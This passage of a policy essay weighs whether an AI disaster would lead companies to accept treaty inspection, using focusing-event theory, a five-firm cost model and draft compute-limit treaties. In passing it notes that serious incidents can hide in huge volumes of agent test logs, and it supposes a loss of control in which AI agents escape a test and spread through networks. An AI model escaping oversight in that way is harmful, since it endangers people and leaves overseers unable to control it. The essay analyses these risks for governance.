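Anthropic's search of its cybersecurity tests gives an idea of the scale. Suppose that an evaluator needs ten minutes to read the record of one run. Reading all 141,000 would take 23,500 hours, or more than two years for a team of six doing nothing else. One person could read about 10,000 in a year. If three runs in the whole set contained a serious incident, the chance that a random sample of 10,000 would include at least one of them is

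1 − (1 − 10,000 ÷ 141,000)³ = 20%.

Evaluators can improve on this by searching for suspicious actions or by having AI agents read the records, as the investigators of the Hugging Face breach did. In Greenblatt's experience, though, the agents often missed important details.

The tests are also unreliable. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that results from one setting may reveal little about how a model behaves in another. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said the problem grows when researchers test several agents working together instead of one model, which is what went wrong at Hugging Face. An evaluator could therefore have full access, publish everything and still reassure the public about a system that later causes harm.

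Transluce and OpenAI have planned a fuller assessment for 2027, which will be a useful test of OpenAI's motives. Transluce will first publish the results of its six-week pilot, including a list of what OpenAI refused to show it. If that report is critical and OpenAI then grants the broader access it has discussed, it will be harder to argue that OpenAI wants only good publicity.

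## Would a worse AI disaster lead companies to accept treaty inspection?

After the AI break-ins of 2026, companies let evaluators in under contracts that the companies can allow to lapse. An AI disaster that killed hundreds of people would put far more pressure on companies. But many disasters change policy very little, and when a disaster does lead to a new policy, that policy may have little to do with the cause.

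### How a disaster changes policy

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis or other jolt that makes officials notice a problem. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out Thomas Birkland's later, narrower definition. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, and it must do harm or reveal that harm is possible. The harm must fall on a particular place or group, and officials and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland calls these "potential focusing events" because nobody can know in advance how much attention one will get.

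Attention alone is not enough to change policy. Kingdon argued that somebody must also have a solution ready, and the political mood must favour it, when people notice the problem. For example, Congress passed the USA Patriot Act before the official commission on the September 11 attacks existed, as Birkland (2019) points out in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*. The political right had wanted many of the act's provisions for years. After school shootings, Americans blamed guns, video games, parents and much else, but Congress mostly passed harsher penalties and funding for school security, which were within its powers.

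The outcome also depends on who gets the blame. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that groups often try to widen or contain an issue after such an event. When the Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, environmental groups named the ship at every opportunity, while oil companies appeared before Congress less often and spoke about spills in general. The companies lost that argument, and Congress ended a long deadlock by passing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Supporters of nuclear power did better after Three Mile Island. The accident had done no visible damage, so they could argue that the backup systems had worked.

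Opponents of change can also win by waiting, because concern falls as people learn what a remedy would cost. Birkland usually looks for an event's effects in the two years after it. The American right-to-know law came within two years of the Bhopal leak, but governments did not finish the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) until more than eight years after it.

International agreements can come faster after a big enough scare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites the September 11 attacks and the Cuban Missile Crisis as threats that led even rival powers to cooperate quickly. But the quickest results needed no inspectors. Ten months after the missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections.

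### The five firms after a disaster

In the invented example of five firms, a disaster cost the industry $10 billion, and verification at one firm made a disaster one percentage point less likely. Suppose that a first disaster leads the firms to expect a $30 billion loss from the next one, because voters would be angrier and new laws harsher. Each firm's share rises from $2 billion to $6 billion, so a firm that accepts verification alone gains

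1% × $6 billion = $60 million.

At the original cost of $50 million, the company accepts inspection without waiting for the others. Tripling the loss is a large change but not an absurd one, since Barnett and King estimate that the damage a typical chemical accident did to other companies' share prices more than tripled after Bhopal.

Treaty inspection would probably cost an AI company more than $50 million because of its secrets. Suppose that the visits themselves cost $50 million and carry a 1.5 percent chance of leaking a secret worth $10 billion. The expected cost is then

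$50 million + 1.5% × $10 billion = $200 million.

A firm acting alone would refuse inspection. But if a treaty binds all five firms, the probability of a disaster falls by five percentage points and each firm gains $300 million, so they all have reason to accept.

| Who admits inspectors | Gain to each of these firms | If inspection costs $50 million | If inspection costs $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
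| One firm alone | $60 million | Accepts | Refuses |
| Three firms under a domestic law, with two rivals abroad | $180 million | Supports the law | Opposes the law |
| All five firms under a treaty | $300 million | Supports the treaty | Supports the treaty |

At the higher cost, a company could sincerely oppose a domestic law and support a treaty that imposed the same inspections. But a company that wanted no inspections could take the same position, because a treaty is much harder to get.

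Anthropic reasoned similarly when it dropped its pledge to pause development. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) pairs this with a reply from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. The centre argued that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should push for stronger regulation, and that its efforts so far seemed to fall short of this.

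The firms might also have a cheaper option. If evaluators hired by contract reduced the risk just as much for $50 million, and all five firms admitted them, each firm would gain a net $250 million instead of $100 million. Companies would then prefer contracts to a treaty as long as foreign rivals also used contracts and governments believed the evaluators. A disaster at a company that already had embedded evaluators would make governments much less likely to believe them.

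### What treaty inspectors would need to see

A treaty's burden on AI companies would depend on what it banned and how closely inspectors had to look. One of the most detailed proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects AI far more capable than humans to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴.

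The draft would also forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The limit is so low because even 16 chips could reach the level that requires approval in about a week and the illegal level in about two years. This rough estimate assumes that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is realistic.

At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. Other checks would include staff interviews, whistleblower reports and challenge inspections. This would be a much heavier burden than the Chemical Weapons Convention has placed on a typical American chemical site, which had about a 1 percent chance of a routine visit each year.

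Baker and colleagues ask what inspectors would have to establish under almost any rule, without proposing particular limits. Inspectors would need to know that a company produced its models the way it declared, and that those models have the properties the rule requires. They would also need to account for all the work done in known data centres and rule out hidden ones.

Accounting for a data centre's work is demanding because a small gap can conceal a lot of computation. Suppose that a site has 10,000 chips running at the same assumed speed for 30 days, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can explain 95 percent of them, 360,000 remain. Those could have performed

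360,000 × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ = 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

enough for an illegal training run under the draft treaty.

Engineers may eventually be able to do these checks without exposing what the chips are working on. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure electricity use. But they think a determined state could get around such tools until engineers have done much more research. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) likewise expected most methods to need years of work. Inspectors could start at once only with simple measures such as counting chips and installing cameras. Scher and Thiergart add that closer access can often make up for missing technology.

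A treaty written in a hurry after an AI disaster would be bad for companies with secrets. It would have to rely on inspectors entering data centres and questioning staff, because more discreet ways to verify compliance would not be ready.

In a proposal from Uppsala University, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari try to limit on-site inspections. They suggest a new international inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, which inspects chemical plants. It would monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing remotely, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. It would also make routine visits to the most important sites.

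Continuous inspection of a private company's plant has a precedent. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, Soviet inspectors monitored a Utah plant owned by Hercules, one of the makers of Agent Orange, while thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years. Hercules was a military contractor, though, so the government that agreed to the inspections was also an important customer.

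### The chemical industry's conditions, applied to AI

Chemical companies accepted treaty inspectors under favourable conditions. First, American companies no longer made chemical weapons, so they lost no business to a ban. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, AI companies would have to stop developing their main product. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, had already used about four times the computation that the draft would allow. Companies would oppose such a treaty because of that ban on development, however considerate the inspectors were.

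A narrower treaty could ban only things that no company admits to wanting, such as models that help people make biological weapons. AI companies could support it as easily as chemical companies supported a ban on nerve gas. But they could not be as confident of passing an inspection, because an AI company may not know everything its model can do, whereas a chemical company knows whether it makes sarin. Even a narrow inspection, like a safety audit, could reveal a dangerous capability that the company didn't know about.

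Andersson Sundén and colleagues make a related point by contrasting sarin, which has no civilian use, with a cluster of chips that can train either medical models or cyberweapons. The contrast is slightly overstated, since chemical inspectors also deal with thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard agent. But those inspectors can identify the substance in a tank, while nobody has an equally reliable test for a dangerous ability in a model.

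Chemical companies also joined negotiations that governments had already begun, but there is no comparable negotiation on AI. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to official statements, its purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and the two countries will also set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared testing methods could help later negotiators decide what to inspect, but neither government has proposed inspecting the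 other's companies.

No AI treaty exists, so AI companies lose no trade by staying outside one. Negotiators could create a much stronger penalty than the trade restrictions in the Chemical Weapons Convention, because AI companies depend on specialised chips from a few suppliers. Scher and colleagues propose restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and suggest sanctions against countries that refuse to join. Losing access to chips would hurt most countries badly, but the threat would be weaker against the United States, which is home to the leading chip designer and could join or block the restrictions itself.

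Baker and colleagues mention a possible reward instead. If inspectors could confirm how foreign customers used American chips, the US government might replace some export bans with checks and let chipmakers sell more. That would give Nvidia a commercial reason to support inspection, but chip buyers such as Anthropic might only see their foreign rivals get more chips.

Chemical companies had also tested the protections for their secrets in at least seven trial inspections. AI companies are gaining some experience with embedded evaluators, but they chose those evaluators themselves. Even METR, which has the best access at Anthropic, does not see the design of Anthropic's models. A treaty inspector might be a Chinese citizen. The potential loss is also larger than at most chemical plants, because a rival who learns a chemical process still has to build a plant, while a thief who copies a model's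 weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, has the finished product.

Inspectors might also take what they know to a competitor. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW limits its inspectors to seven years of service. If an AI inspectorate had the same rule, people with valuable knowledge would regularly leave it, and companies would be eager to hire them.

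Finally, many governments wanted chemical inspections. In 2026, according to The Straits Times, President Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails on AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. A disaster could change government support faster than the other four conditions, since leaders can reverse themselves in a week. A reversal could also start negotiations and produce a trade penalty, but it would not make a company's secrets safer.

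### Other ways companies and governments could react

Companies might become more secretive after a disaster. Families of the dead would sue, and their lawyers could use an inspector's critical report as evidence that the company had known of the danger. The Canadian chemical companies that refused to sign a voluntary statement of principles in 1983 similarly feared that a judge would use it against them. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to let outsiders write down as little as possible. Keeping reports confidential would reduce this risk, but a court might still order the company to hand them over.

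Refusing inspection could also be expensive, since jurors might suspect that the company was hiding something. Lawsuits would give the company responsible for the disaster the strongest reason to stay silent. Its rivals might want an inspector's report as evidence that they had been more careful.

Those rivals would also have a reason to keep the blame on one company. They could say that the company had ignored warnings or used methods nobody else used. If the public believed them, customers would move to competitors, as some moved from ChatGPT to Claude in February 2026. The shared loss in the five-firm example would then shrink instead of tripling. Rivals might invite more evaluators to show that they were different, but would have little reason to ask for a treaty.

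This strategy would be less convincing if several companies had already reported similar failures. After the break-ins of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic would each struggle to argue that a deadly break-in could happen only at the other company.

A government might not wait for companies to agree. It could require inspections as a condition of operating, as it does for drug factories and nuclear plants, or take control of the most advanced AI projects. Scher and Thiergart assume in their study of verification that governments will play a major part in AI development. In that case a company's reputation would matter much less, because the state would decide whether to admit foreign inspectors.

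State control could make treaty inspection harder. If the military ran the leading AI laboratories, officials would worry about inspections exposing secrets at every one, as officials did about sensitive chemical sites in 1991.

The public could also turn against the technology itself, as Germans did with nuclear power after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Germany's decision to close its reactors fits Kingdon's argument about ready solutions, because opponents of nuclear power already had a plan. The country had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and its government had postponed the closures only months before the accident.

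Birkland notes that Fukushima revived the debate over nuclear power in both the United States and Europe, but that people in different countries drew different conclusions. The United States, for example, kept its reactors running.

International inspectors regularly visited German reactors to check that nobody was diverting nuclear material to weapons. Those visits could not save the industry, because Germans were afraid of a meltdown. Inspections could fail to protect AI companies in the same way if inspectors checked for weapons work while the public feared losing control of AI.

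A country that rejected advanced AI would probably still want inspectors, since it would fear systems built elsewhere. A ban can be combined with inspections, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues. But the law would then have closed part of the companies' business, and they would be admitting inspectors for that reason rather than in the hope of saving it.

### How the type of disaster matters

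If terrorists used an AI model to make a biological weapon, they would get much of the blame. Governments would probably respond first with police powers, as they did after September 11, and might also restrict who could use the most capable models. Inspectors could check whether companies' safeguards against such misuse worked, but they could do little about a model whose developer had already published its weights, because people all over the world would have copies.

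An accident with a legitimate system, such as software that gave thousands of patients the wrong dose of a medicine, would look more like a faulty product, which courts and national regulators already deal with. Foreign governments would want to know whether their hospitals used the same software, but they could find out without inspecting the developer's laboratory.

A loss of control is the type of disaster most likely to lead to a treaty. If AI agents escaped from a company's test, spread through computer networks in several countries and shut down hospitals, each government would have reason to fear foreign laboratories, which it could not regulate through domestic law. China and the United States would each want assurance about the other's companies.

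Even after a worse disaster, people would argue about the cause. The company might say that an employee had set up the test badly, or that its safeguards had stopped something worse, much as the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island. Investigators would find the cause harder to establish than that of a chemical leak, because they might have more records than people can read, as they did after the Hugging Face breach.

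Harm that builds up slowly might produce no focusing event at all. DeLeo and colleagues argue that even COVID-19, which killed millions, does not fit the usual definition, because it was neither sudden nor confined to one place and experts had expected a pandemic. It dominated the attention of Congress and the media, but by early 2021 the researchers saw little sign that officials had drawn lessons for similar hazards. Officials might likewise draw few lessons from widespread job losses or a gradual rise in AI-assisted fraud.

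### Whether smaller incidents help

DeLeo and colleagues cite research which found that new policy tends to follow accumulated experience with a problem rather than a single event. Kingdon thought that one event could look like a fluke, while two close together suggested a trend. The chemical industry's history fits both ideas, since the American right-to-know law followed Seveso, Love Canal, Bhopal and the leak at Institute, not Bhopal alone.

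Smaller AI incidents could make inspection easier to introduce in the same way. They have already led companies to write rules on what outsiders may access and publish, and a government could copy the best of these rules into law after a disaster. Evaluators are also learning which records they need to see.

But people can get used to bad news. Birkland suggests that where disasters are common, one more teaches experts little, and decades of American school shootings have not settled the argument over guns. The AI incidents of 2026 barely moved opinion in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. They also left the industry with outside evaluators and a White House accord, which an executive could cite after the next incident and ask for time to let them work.

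So the smaller incidents have probably done more to prepare governments for compulsory domestic inspection than for a treaty. Contracts with evaluators give lawmakers a model for what a domestic inspector should see, but they are little help in working out how to admit one from a rival power.

### The case for a Bhopal-like effect, and the case against

One reason for optimism is that only a handful of firms build the most advanced models, so negotiators would have far fewer sites to argue about than the 1,900 or so that the CWC covered in the United States. The leading companies have also already said they need their rivals to be under the same restraints. After a deadly loss of control, they might have to choose between inspection and a ban. A treaty that let them keep operating would then look attractive, and they might even ask for wider inspections than governments had planned, as chemical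 companies did in 1991.

Governments would be more willing too. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five international security agreements in *Governing dual-use technologies* and concluded that the openness countries accept on AI will probably depend on how dangerous they think it is. If they are right, leaders who now reject intrusive inspections might accept them after a disaster. Scher and colleagues want a treaty text ready for that moment. Scher and Thiergart think working verification methods could themselves encourage countries to negotiate.

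Bhopal does not support this argument, because the leak did not lead chemical companies to accept treaty inspection. It led to a domestic disclosure law and Responsible Care, and the industry already supported a weapons treaty before the leak. If an AI disaster followed the same course, it would bring a new law and a stronger voluntary programme within a few years, but treaty inspection would still be a long way off.

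AI companies also have more to lose from inspection than most chemical companies did, and alarm fades. If it fades within Birkland's two years, engineers would have less time to finish and test the methods that protect secrets than Scher and Thiergart think many of those methods need. Companies could use up those two years by supporting inspection in principle while objecting to the details. Drug companies objected to routine visits even though nobody was proposing to station inspectors in their plants permanently.

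Even a treaty that companies supported might not last. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia stopped American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year because of Western support for Ukraine. A dispute over another issue could similarly disrupt an AI treaty between the United States and China.

As of November 2026, the stronger case is that a worse disaster would not lead companies to accept treaty inspection. A disaster that year would probably have led to compulsory inspection by national governments instead, since they could have acted alone and hired inspectors they trusted. The case for treaty inspection would become much stronger if the United States and China began negotiating inspections and tested them in a few data centres before a disaster. Companies would then have evidence about the risk to their secrets, and leaders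 would have an agreement they could sign while the public was still paying attention.
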